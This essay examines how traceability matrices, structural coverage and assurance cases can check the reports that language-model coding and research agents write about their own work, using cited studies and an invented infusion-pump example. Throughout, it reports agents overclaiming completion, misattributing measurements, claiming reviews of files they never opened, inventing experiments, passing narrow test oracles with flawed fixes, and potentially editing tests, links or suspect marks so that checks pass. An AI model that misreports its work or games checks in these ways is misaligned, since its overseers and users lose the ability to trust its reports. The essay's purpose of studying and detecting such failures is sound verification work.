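# Traceability matrices and assurance cases as a check on claims written by language-model agents

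## Claims, evidence and agents that write both

A traceability matrix is a table that links each software requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety. Engineers who build software for aircraft, cars and medical devices use both so that outsiders can check their claims about a program. Language-model agents now do much of the same work, and one agent typically writes the code, the tests and the report on what it did. It is therefore unclear how well a matrix or an assurance case can check a claim when the agent that wrote the claim can also edit the files that should support it.

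### What an agent does in one task

An agent is a language model that uses tools to edit files and run commands, and reports what it did. A coding agent starts from an instruction in ordinary language, often with an existing codebase and a few example cases. It reads the files, edits them, runs the program or its tests, reads the output and edits again. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this loop under controlled conditions by having coding agents build or improve other agents. Each coding agent got a written requirement and a private workspace, and could submit snapshots of its work to be scored on the example cases. The researchers then froze one version and ran it on cases the coding agent had never seen.

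The agent usually ends the task by reporting what it changed, what it ran and what the results were. A research agent works similarly, but its commands run experiments and its report is mostly about numerical results.

An artifact is any file the work produces, such as a requirement, code, a test, a log, a result file or the report itself. The software that runs the agent can also record the run as it happens. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) calls this record a trajectory and proposes that reviewers treat it as an engineering document in its own right. A trajectory includes the agent's tool calls, the files it looked at, its edits and its test activity. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a simpler scheme with two records per run, one of what the agent changed on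 disk and one of what it said. Checking a report means comparing what the agent said with what it left on disk and in the log.

Human developers also write their own tests and summaries. But a developer who hands a task to an agent often reads the report without having watched any of the steps, and a later agent may resume the work from that same report. In several industrial projects, Ullrich and colleagues saw agents rely on wrong assumptions, work from outdated information and leave placeholders for missing functionality. They warn that tests written by the same agent may rest on the same assumptions as the code, in which case the tests pass without exposing a wrong assumption.

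### Claims and what supports them

A claim is a checkable statement in a report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies such claims in logs of real working sessions. In one session, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that creates tables and told the user that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had made the edit, but its claim about the effect was false. The routine was discarding every database statement it received because each one began with a comment.

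Evidence is whatever in the artifacts bears on a claim, such as a test result, a measurement, an analysis or the code itself. Yang and colleagues require it to match the claim's object, conditions and state. A test of one component does not support a claim about another, and a test of one version of the code does not support a claim about a later version. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, breaks an item of evidence into five parts, (h, c, p, o, w), where h is a fingerprint of the exact source code, c is the check, p is the phase that the run reached, o is the operation at issue and w is the observation on record. A result can be genuine and still not support a claim because one of these parts does not fit the claim.

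An unsupported claim is a statement in a report that either contradicts the artifacts or goes beyond what they support. Yang and colleagues found at least one such claim in more than a third of the reports they sampled. They note that a lack of support does not by itself make a claim false.

A trace link is a recorded connection between two artifacts, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. NASA's *SWE-052*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, requires project managers to keep such links in both directions, so that a reader can start from a requirement and find its tests, or start from a piece of code and find the requirement it serves. Each link is itself a claim entered by a person or a program, for example that a particular test checks a particular requirement.

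Every test runs the program and then uses a test oracle to decide whether it behaved correctly. The oracle is often a single line, and it can check much less than the test's name suggests. Gao's main example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold output in a buffer until a "flush" operation sends it on. In one Django component, an explicit flush had no effect, and the agents' task was to fix it. The official test writes some text, flushes, writes again, and then checks that a flush reached the underlying output at some point.

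An agent running on the Qwen3-Coder model put a flush inside the write operation. The official test passed because the writes triggered the flush that the oracle checked for, but an explicit flush still did nothing. The new code also crashed on outputs that can write but not flush, which had worked before. An agent running on another model, Devstral, repaired the flush operation itself and also passed, so the official test's results could not distinguish the two repairs. Gao then cleared the record of flushes after the first write, called flush, and checked the record again. This time the Devstral repair passed and the Qwen one failed.

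### Why safety standards ask for records

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, and each industry has its own standard for it. DO-178C covers software in aircraft. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that such software meets the airworthiness rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, including their software, and IEC 62304 covers software in medical devices. Under all three, more dangerous software needs more work. DO-178C sets the software's level by the severity of the failure it could contribute to. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, defines four integrity levels, from A, the least stringent, to D, the most. AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016),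 the American edition of IEC 62304, has three safety classes.

All of these standards require more than a developer's assurance that the software works. DO-178C sets out objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence, including trace links, that would show they have been met. The applicant must produce that evidence and give it to the FAA on request. Under ISO 26262, a reviewer must confirm that a piece of work provides "sufficient and convincing evidence" of its contribution to safety. The introduction to IEC 62304 calls for a demonstration that the software does what its makers intend without unacceptable risk.

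A sincere and competent developer can still be wrong about whether software works. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices that predates its current quality rules, gives several reasons. Most programs are too complex to test exhaustively, so in most cases testing alone cannot establish that the software is fit for use. A program's branches can hide a defect until long after release. A small edit in one place can cause serious trouble in another, and the person making the edit may never have met the people who wrote the original. The FDA therefore defines software validation as "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence", and it prefers an independent examiner where possible. These reasons apply just as well to software written by an agent.

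### What a report can get wrong

A report makes claims about what the agent built, tested and measured. It can be right about one and wrong about another, and Wang and colleagues found a case of each.

An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misdescribed the program it delivered. It had revised the program over several rounds, and the benchmark kept the third-round version. The agent's final report listed improvements to one file, including a safer way of writing output, that it had made only in the fourth round. The delivered copy of that file was byte-for-byte identical to the one the agent had started with.

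An agent on GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its bug-repair program produced the required output on both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. An agent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own records showed that one of them had scored 36 in one round and 22 in another. Its report also left out four drops in score that it had recorded earlier.

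A checker needs different files for each kind of claim. The checker reads the delivered code to verify a claim about what the agent built. A claim about testing requires the test, its oracle and a log that records the version tested. A measurement requires a result file and its provenance, the record of which run, code and data produced the number.

None of the three cases shows whether the agent made a mistake or set out to mislead. Establishing that a false statement was meant to deceive would require knowing how the model came to produce it, which a test log does not record. A check on the report does not need to determine intent, because it compares the claim with the artifacts, and a reading from the wrong machine fails to support the claim in either case. Yang and colleagues built their automatic detector along these lines. It gets the report and the records from before the report,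 but not what the agent later admitted.

An agent that has simply made a mistake leaves its files as they were, so someone can still find the mismatch with its report. But an agent that can respond to the check can also change the test, the log or the trace link until they agree with the report. It may do this to mislead, or only to get a failing check to pass. In both cases, the check passes even though the files are wrong.

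### An invented example: the infusion pump

The example below is invented, and it will serve for every check from here on. An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. An agent has the task of writing the pump's software to three requirements:

- **R1:** refuse any dose above the drug's limit.
- **R2:** sound an alarm within 2 seconds of a blocked line.
- **R3:** log every refused dose.

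The agent reports that it has implemented all three requirements, that all 12 tests pass and that the alarm takes 1.3 seconds. It also links each requirement to code and to a test. The tests did pass when the agent ran them, and 1.3 seconds is a real reading, but there are still four defects.

**D1.** The test for R2 checks that the alarm sounds but not when, so an alarm that took a full minute to sound would pass. As in the Django case, the test checks less than the requirement specifies. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that similarly claimed more than a narrow test supported. It started a software plugin against a stand-in for the real program, saw it finish in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

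**D2.** The agent measured the 1.3 seconds on another pump configuration. This is misattribution, a real number reported as the result of a run that did not produce it. The delay on this pump could be shorter or longer. The same thing happened in a session where an agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy" in production. The health check was real, but its output was for an older version, and the new one had not started yet. D2 also makes D1 worse, since the test does not check the timing and this measurement is the only other evidence for it.

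**D3.** The link for R3 leads to a general logging function, and the linked test passes because it checks only that this function writes a line. The code that refuses a dose never calls the function, so refusals go unrecorded. A check for missing links alone would not catch this, because R3 is linked to both code and a test. In a similar real case, an agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page's requests still specified a limit of 100, so the new default did not apply.

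**D4.** The agent edited the dose-limit code after the test run that it cites for R1. The edit might have only renamed a variable, or it might have reversed the comparison so that the pump accepts the doses it should refuse. The cited run can't show which, because it tested the earlier code. Under the FDA guidance, the developer has to re-establish that the software is valid after any change, even a small one. The rule is supported by an analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Software failures accounted for 242 of them, and 192 of those involved defects introduced by changes made after the software's first production and distribution.

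Only D3 means that the pump certainly fails a requirement. The pump might work perfectly despite D1, D2 and D4. The alarm may well sound in time and the edited limit may hold, but the agent has reported both as established when nothing in its files establishes either.

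## How often agents report more than their files support

Researchers have measured unsupported claims in the papers that research agents write about their own experiments and in the reports that coding agents give at the end of ordinary software tasks. The share of papers with a failure ranges from 5% for one agent to 100% for several others. Much of that spread comes from differences between models, but some comes from differences in what each study counts as a failure and who judges it.

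### Papers on open research problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 open research problems. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed unpublished follow-up studies to their own papers. For each problem, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, plus a written specification. It had to return a new paper with the code and logs behind it, and had no time limit.

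An open problem has no reference answer, so the graders used lists of questions that the scientists had edited. One list, the integrity check, covers whether a paper can be trusted regardless of what it found. Its questions include whether the reported numbers trace to a log, whether the described method matches the code, whether the agent did the work it lists, and whether it kept test data out of development. The specification gave the agents these rules in advance. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, graded every submission four times, and a submission passed a question only if it did so in at least three of the four gradings. A submission failed if it failed any question.

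Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed.

| Agent | Submissions that passed, of 15 | Integrity questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

The pass count is a strict measure because a paper must pass every question. The check had about 18 questions per submission, and an agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each one would pass all 18 only about 15% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 could therefore have ended up with four passes while failing only a few questions per paper. Strictness does not explain why six agents had no passes. They failed at least a third of the questions, and none of their papers would have passed even if the threshold had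 been 90% of the questions.

The most common failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 submissions. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Only two submissions presented results that the agent had typed into the code rather than computed. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reviewed the judge's written reasons and found that typical failures were fairly undramatic. One agent reported 400 rounds of training, but its logs recorded 320. Another reported running an experiment with ten different random seeds when it had used nine.

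Some of these errors got past checks the agents had written for themselves. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but took the list of runs from the launch script rather than the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments were missing. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them the agent had either treated a limited check as proof of something broader or accepted a result despite contrary evidence.

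### Whether another judge would agree

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the most successful contestant, so its verdicts may be biased. The integrity result changed between its four gradings for only 11 of the 135 submissions, which shows that its verdicts are stable but not that they are correct.

Lee and colleagues also asked the original scientists to read some of the papers. The automated grading agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had met its research goal. This supports the grading of the scientific questions, but it provides little evidence about the integrity check, because the scientists were not asked to compare each paper with its files.

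More direct evidence comes from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and questions. It passed 12 on integrity, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 6, and the two judges agreed on 22 of the 30. Both found the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest by a wide margin. A Claude model had no evident reason to favor OpenAI's agents, so favoritism is unlikely to explain that ranking, although 30 papers are too few to settle it. The total of 21 passes is much less secure than the ranking, because a more lenient judge could well have passed noticeably more papers.

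### Audits by people, and the earlier figures

Human auditors found a similar spread between agents. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), three agents each wrote 39 papers across 13 areas of computer science. Two of the researchers then read every paper alongside its code, logs and result files. They recorded a results mismatch when a number in the paper differed from the files, and a settings mismatch when the paper described a component that the code lacked or a setting that differed from the configuration. A paper could have both. They counted fake references separately, including both works that do not exist and real works with wrong bibliographic details.

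Codex (GPT-5.4) wrote papers that did not match their files in 5% of cases and had fake references in 8%. The rates were 31% and 36% for Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6), and 77% and 72% for Kimi Code (Kimi K2.5). The two auditors judged each paper jointly, so the rates depend on one shared reading, but borderline cases cannot explain the gap in mismatches between Codex (2 of 39 papers) and Kimi Code (30 of 39).

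Despite Codex's low rate, the auditors judged 41% of its papers to have too little experimental evidence, often because the agent had presented the work as a small pilot study. An accurate report of a weak experiment is still useful because readers can see how weak the experiment is.

A reader who sees only the paper is unlikely to catch a mismatch between it and the files. An automated reviewer without access to the files gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as its average for human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewing agents that could open the files scored the same papers 0.85 points lower. These agents also had different instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop.

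Two studies from 2025 reported similar problems with older models. One of them, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. The researchers tested their coding agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on only ten of the benchmark's 201 tasks, which they had picked by hand. The figure also combines invented results with invalid experiments, and an agent can report an invalid experiment accurately.

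*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) gives no rates but describes one way that fabrication starts. The system it covers extends a published paper, writes up the results and revises the draft after comments from an AI reviewer. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, the writing agent often invented them, and the review score then went up. Telling the agent not to invent data was not enough. Giving it a detailed, structured summary of the real results helped more, but at least two of the three papers that the researchers released still described side experiments that the system had never run. The researchers had picked those three as the best-looking of 18.

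All of these audits relied on the agents' files, which outsiders often lack. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 research systems and found that 20 release their code but only 9 release random seeds or execution traces. For most systems, then, an outsider can read the code but cannot see the run that produced a given number. The survey did not test whether any of the published material still runs, so the number of systems with reproducible results may be lower.

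### Ordinary software work

The research benchmarks use hard, unusual tasks, and an agent that cannot finish a task has more chances to overstate its progress. For everyday programming, the best estimate comes from Yang and colleagues, who drew 500 recorded working sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. They found an unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports, or 37%. They did not count a claim as unsupported merely because the agent had skipped a test. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate for such sessions is between about 33% and 42%.

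The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, for example by saying that a feature worked when the records did not show that it did. The sample excludes errors that users missed, so the proportion may be different across all errors. Resolving each problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of the agent's working time.

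*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, includes a typical case. A developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the whole chain was complete. The developer's next message reported a database error caused by a missing column that the feature needed. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the problems that developers raised in the study, which is not comparable with the 37% above because that figure is a share of reports.

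Agents also falsely reported completion in the agent-building tasks that Wang and colleagues set. The records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion. One agent, running on Qwen3.6, called its web-research program validated and said that all its citations resolved, although the scoring feedback one round earlier had shown no matching citations. A reviewer with limited time would do well to start with the reports that claim success.

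Most of these studies depend on someone's interpretation of a report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) reduced that dependence by testing whether agents had opened the files they were asked to review, which a program can check. They gave 12 models sets of documents or code small enough to fit in each model's context window. A file counted as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools.

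Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those runs the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 213 it did not disclose the gap. Together these make up 80% of the incomplete runs and 55% of all runs. Claude Opus 4.8 classified the wording of the reports, but the count of unopened files did not depend on the model. The researchers had planted defects, and agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

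The developers of these models know about the problem. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's published safety assessments for its Claude 5 models include a score for false completion claims, and that OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviors found in coding work.

A model's record on one kind of work does not predict its record on another. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity check on six research papers, while Claude Opus 5 passed on none. Claude Opus 5 did better in the file reviews, where it gave a misleading account of its coverage in 36 of 100 runs, compared with 56 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An organization that wants to know how far to trust an agent's reports would have to test the agent on the organization's own kind of task.

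### Whether newer models do better

The newest models do better on research papers. OpenAI's agents passed 6 times with GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 times with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 had no passes, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 4. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 5 passed a smaller share of the integrity questions than Claude Opus 4.8. Each count is based on 15 problems and a single judge model.

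Agents may have improved even though 84% of submissions failed *Into the Unknown*, compared with the 80% from 2025. The later test used harder problems and many more questions, and one wrong answer was enough to fail a paper.

The evidence for ordinary software work is thinner and, if anything, suggests that self-reports are becoming less accurate. Yang and colleagues cite the analysis of 20,574 sessions as showing that inaccurate self-reports have become a larger share of the problems developers raise. That could happen because agents misreport more often, or because they now make fewer mistakes of other kinds. Smyth and colleagues tested only one generation of Claude and GPT models, so their figures cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers have so far measured improvement only in agents that were given the integrity rules and had to hand over their logs, and most everyday users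 of coding agents impose neither condition.

### Which failures a trace link could expose

Requiring every claim to link to an artifact would catch work that never happened. An invented ablation study has no log, a nonexistent reference has no source, and a file the agent never opened does not appear in the record of its tool calls. This works only if the list of things to link comes from somewhere other than the agent's own account of its work. Claude Fable 5's 41 completed runs could all have been linked perfectly, and the four missing experiments would still have gone unnoticed. Linking each item in the original plan to a run would have exposed them.

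Contradictions between a report and its files are different, because a claim can be wrong even when it is linked to a file. A link from the claim of 400 training rounds to the training log takes a reviewer to the right file, but a person or program still has to open the log to find that it records 320. The same is true when the method described in the report differs from the code. In the infusion pump example, the link for R1 leads to a real test run, and only comparing versions shows that the agent edited the code afterwards.

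Links are least useful when the evidence is real but does not establish the claim. A number may come from the wrong run, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues found to be the usual problem with the unsupported numbers they examined. A passing test may be too narrow, like the pump's alarm test, which ignores timing. The agent may also have altered the test to make it pass.

The experiment may also be invalid. Miyai and colleagues describe a system for telling images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones. The standard evaluation code processes images in batches, and each batch contains only one of the two kinds. Their agent repeatedly wrote methods that used statistics computed across a batch, so the scores depended on which kind of image the batch contained. The apparent improvement was false. Every link from such a paper to its code and results could be correct, and finding the error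 would still take someone who knows how the evaluation works.

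## How a traceability matrix works and what it can show

In *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) gave requirements traceability its usual definition, which covers a requirement's links back to the person or document it came from and forward to code and tests. Engineers already had traceability matrices and plenty of software for making them, but companies still had so much trouble with traceability that Gotel and Finkelstein reviewed more than 100 tools and research products, and consulted more than 100 practitioners, to find out why.

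They attributed most of the problems to poor records of where requirements came from. A matrix usually starts with the written requirements, so it cannot expose a mistake in them. Suppose the hospital wanted the infusion pump's alarm to sound within 1 second of a blocked line, but whoever wrote R2 put 2 seconds. Every link from R2 onwards could be correct and the alarm would still come too late. The same can happen when an agent turns a user's instruction into a list of requirements, so someone has to compare that list with the instruction before relying on the matrix.

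### The forward and backward checks

Let R be the set of requirements, C the set of code units (functions, for example) and T the set of tests. The links form two relations:

- **I**, a subset of R × C, contains the pair (r, c) if someone has recorded that code unit c implements requirement r.
- **V**, a subset of R × T, contains the pair (r, t) if someone has recorded that test t verifies requirement r.

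The forward check starts from the requirements and looks for gaps, which are requirements with no code or no test:

- Requirements without code = {r ∈ R : there is no c ∈ C with (r, c) ∈ I}
- Requirements without tests = {r ∈ R : there is no t ∈ T with (r, t) ∈ V}

The backward check starts from the code and the tests. It looks for orphans, which no requirement accounts for:

- Orphan code = {c ∈ C : there is no r ∈ R with (r, c) ∈ I}
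- Orphan tests = {t ∈ T : there is no r ∈ R with (r, t) ∈ V}

The matrix is complete if all four sets are empty. In a grid with one row per requirement and one column per test, a gap is an empty row and an orphan is an empty column. Many projects instead use one row per requirement, with columns for its design, code and tests. In that layout a gap is an empty cell, which NASA treats as a sign that the tests need more work.

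Suppose the pump agent had written no test for R3 and had added a function that lets a nurse override the dose limit. The forward check would show that R3 has no test, and the backward check would show the override. The override is more dangerous because it defeats R1 and nobody asked for it. Tests written from the requirements would probably miss it, because no requirement mentions it.

NASA's handbook tells the project team and its assurance staff to discuss each orphan, decide whether the software needs it and, if so, add the missing requirement. This works when the people who add requirements are not just trying to make the check pass. An agent with write access to the requirements could add "R4: allow a nurse to override the dose limit" and link the function to it. That would leave no orphans, even though nobody had decided whether nurses should be able to override the limit.

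Both checks require only one link. R3 needs two pieces of code, one that writes to the log and one that refuses the dose and calls the first, but a link to either satisfies the forward check. The number of links a requirement needs depends on its meaning, so a set operation cannot determine it.

### How finely to link

The granularity of a link is the size of the things it connects. If the pump's whole program is one file and the matrix links requirements to files, then C has one member. All three requirements link to that file, so the backward check finds no orphans even though the file contains the override function. Linking to functions would expose the override. Linking to individual lines would also expose an override that the agent had hidden as an extra condition in the dose check.

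Finer links take more work to create and maintain. In a program with 40 functions and 2,000 lines, someone has to account for 40 units when linking by function and 2,000 when linking by line, and nearly every edit disturbs a line-level link.

The requirements can also be too coarse. A requirement that the pump "deliver drugs safely" could link to any code in the program. Splitting R3 into "write a log entry on request" and "request a log entry whenever the pump refuses a dose" would help reveal D3, the defect in which refusals go unrecorded. The agent would then have to find code for each half, and no code exists for the second. It could still enter a false link, but a reviewer could spot it much more easily.

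### Chains from the system to the code

Under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, developers split requirements in stages. System requirements cover the whole aircraft or a system within it. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough to write code from directly. Developers link each stage to the next in both directions. They also link requirements to test cases, test cases to the procedures that run them, and procedures to their results.

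The pump is a medical device, so DO-178C does not apply to it, but its alarm shows how such a chain would look:

- **System requirement:** warn staff before a blocked line harms the patient.
- **High-level requirement (R2):** sound an alarm within 2 seconds of a blocked line.
- **Low-level requirement:** read the line pressure every 0.1 seconds, and start the alarm after three high readings in a row.
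- **Code:** the functions that read the sensor and sound the alarm.

A reviewer can check this one step at a time. Three readings take at most 0.3 seconds, which leaves 1.7 seconds for the alarm to start. If R2 were linked directly to the code, the reviewer would have to work out the timing from the program.

Some requirements have no parent, and DO-178C calls these derived requirements. A designer might decide that the software should restart the pressure sensor whenever it stops responding, although no system requirement calls for this. The developer must justify derived requirements and pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, because a sensible design choice can create a new danger. For example, the pump cannot detect a blocked line while its sensor is restarting.

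Less dangerous software needs fewer links. At level D, the lowest level for which DO-178C sets any objectives, developers do not have to trace requirements down to the code. NASA sorts software into classes by its use. Class A is for human spaceflight, class B for other space missions, and class C mainly for mission support and aircraft. Class D covers basic research and engineering software, and class F covers office and business systems. The agency requires these links:

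| Link | Classes A, B and C | Class D | Class F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level requirements to software requirements | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software requirements to system hazards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software requirements to design components | Yes | No | No |
| Design components to code | Yes | No | No |
| Software requirements to verifications | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software requirements to non-conformances | Yes | Yes | Yes |

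A verification is a test or other check that the software meets a requirement, and a non-conformance is a recorded failure to meet one. Class D and class F projects don't have to include links to code, so a team working in either class could follow every linking rule and still not discover that its program contains a function nobody asked for.

The links to hazards help a reviewer decide where to look first. In the pump, R1, the dose limit, guards against an overdose, while R3 only records refused doses. A reviewer with only an hour should start with R1, and a link from R1 to the overdose hazard would make that clear even to someone new to the project.

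### Suspect links

A correct link can become wrong when the artifact at either end changes, so some traceability tools mark the link as suspect after such a change. A tool can do this by storing a fingerprint of each artifact when a person confirms the link. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes it. The tool later recomputes both fingerprints and marks the link if either one differs. A reviewer then examines the change and clears the mark, and the tool stores the new fingerprints.

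This is the only check in the matrix that D4 triggers. In D4, the agent edited the dose-limit code after the test run it cites. The check marks the link from R1 to that code as suspect, but not the links from R1 to its tests, because neither the requirement nor the tests changed. A reviewer who looks only at the marked link could read the edited function, decide that it still implements R1 and clear the mark without running any tests.

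A tool can avoid this by spreading the mark from the code to the requirement and on to its tests. It can also record which version of the code each test result belongs to. In a large program, however, one edit to a shared function can then mark hundreds of links as suspect. Most will turn out to be fine, and reviewers who see many false alarms may start clearing marks in bulk.

A mark shows only that something has changed, not whether the change matters. Clearing the mark is just another edit to the matrix and requires no new evidence unless the project requires someone to rerun the tests first. An agent with permission to clear its own marks could remove the only sign of D4 in one step.

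Simpler matrices have no marks to clear. NASA lets small projects keep their links in a spreadsheet, a simple database or a text document, but warns that these do not update themselves when a requirement or a design changes. The same is true of a table an agent writes into a text file at the end of its task. The table describes the links as they were at that point and would not show D4.

### Structural coverage as a cross-check

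People and agents declare trace links, but a tool can measure which code a test runs. This measurement is called structural coverage. Let E(t) be the set of code units that run during test t. Removing every E(t) from C leaves the code that no test ran.

DO-178C requires developers to measure code coverage using tests written from the requirements. If those tests leave some code unexecuted, the developer has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing. The code may serve no purpose and should then be removed, or it may be meant for another configuration of the system.

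Coverage can expose a false link. Suppose the agent had hidden the override function from the backward check by linking it to R1. The function would no longer be an orphan, but the tests for R1 only submit doses and never request an override, so the function would never run and the coverage report would list it as unexecuted. A tool can check any single requirement in the same way. If none of the requirement's tests run any of the code linked to it, at least one link is wrong or the tests are inadequate.

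The standard sets three levels of test coverage. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the pump refuses a dose if it is above the drug's limit or if the drug has no limit on file. One test with an oversized dose is enough to run the line that refuses it. Testing both outcomes of the decision requires a second test, with an acceptable dose. Neither test uses a drug with no limit on file, so both would pass even if the check for that condition were broken. The level A rule requires a third test for that condition. Under this rule, a decision with n independent conditions needs at least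 n + 1 tests.

Even the strictest coverage measure records only that code ran, not whether the test oracle checked anything about the result. A test that runs the whole program and then passes unconditionally would contribute as much coverage as one that checks the result carefully.

### The pump's matrix

The agent's matrix for the pump could look like this, with ten tests of the dose limit, one of the alarm and one of the log:

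| Requirement | Code | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: refuse any dose above the drug's limit | C1, checks the dose | T1 to T10 | All passed |
| R2: sound an alarm within 2 seconds of a blocked line | C2, sounds the alarm | T11 | Passed |
| R3: log every refused dose | C3, writes a line to the log | T12 | Passed |

Every requirement has code and a test, and every code unit and test has a requirement. All four sets of unlinked items are empty, so the matrix is complete, but the pump still has all four defects.

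D1 passes because T11 does test the alarm. T11's oracle ignores the timing, but the matrix doesn't show this because the cell holds only the test's name. D2, the alarm time measured on another pump configuration, is outside the matrix because the table has no column for measurements. Adding one would not help much. The cell would hold the figure of 1.3 seconds and a link to a genuine result file, and someone would still have to notice that the file came from the wrong configuration.

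D3 passes because the checks treat the link from R3 to C3 like a correct one. D4 also passes the forward and backward checks, and only a suspect mark would reveal it.

Coverage looks just as good. C1 runs in the first ten tests, C2 in T11 and C3 in T12, so every function runs at least once. But the detailed records contain a clue to D3, because some of the first ten tests make the pump refuse a dose and C3 doesn't run in any of them. A reviewer who looked up those tests would see that refusing a dose does not lead to a log entry. An overall coverage figure doesn't show this, so the reviewer would have to think to check those tests.

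A complete matrix therefore shows that somebody entered a link for every requirement, every code unit and every test. Someone still has to read both R2 and T11 to find out whether the test is good enough. The two checks are much more useful when they fail, because a requirement with no test is nearly always a real problem, and a program can find it in seconds. A reviewer can run both checks first and use the time saved to read the tests.

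### How well people keep their links

Human engineers often struggle to produce even a complete matrix. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined the traceability records in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration. They found nine widespread problems, which made it harder for the regulator to evaluate the products' safety promptly.

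Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, reports that all ten manufacturers had tried to follow the agency's guidance, but nearly all of the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some links were missing or redundant, and in places a whole path from one kind of artifact to another was absent. Poor granularity also made it hard to see why particular links existed. *Mind the Gap* (Rempel, Mäder and colleagues, 2014) compared the links in seven safety-critical projects with the applicable guidelines and found that none fully complied.

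These are small samples, but they come from work where engineers have the most reason to keep good links. One explanation is that teams often add the links late. Rempel describes traceability in practice as unplanned and frequently an afterthought, done by people whose mistakes often go unnoticed. A matrix that a team writes just before a review cannot have guided the work, and the team may be relying on memory to say which test was meant for which requirement. An agent that writes its matrix at the end of a task does much the same thing.

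Cost is another explanation. Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz (2023), in *Why don't we trace?*, surveyed 55 practitioners and interviewed 14, including eight who had taken the survey. Of those who answered the question, 80% agreed that cost was the main obstacle to better traceability, but only 37% thought the costs outweighed the benefits. The researchers found most participants through LinkedIn, Reddit and email, and people who care about traceability may have been more likely to reply.

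The interviews help explain why people neglect something they consider worthwhile. One product owner said that the people who benefit from the links are mostly not the ones who do the work of creating them. Gotel and Finkelstein had reported a similar imbalance almost 30 years earlier. Much of the work is also tedious. Another product owner linked related tasks by copying each one's web address into the others by hand.

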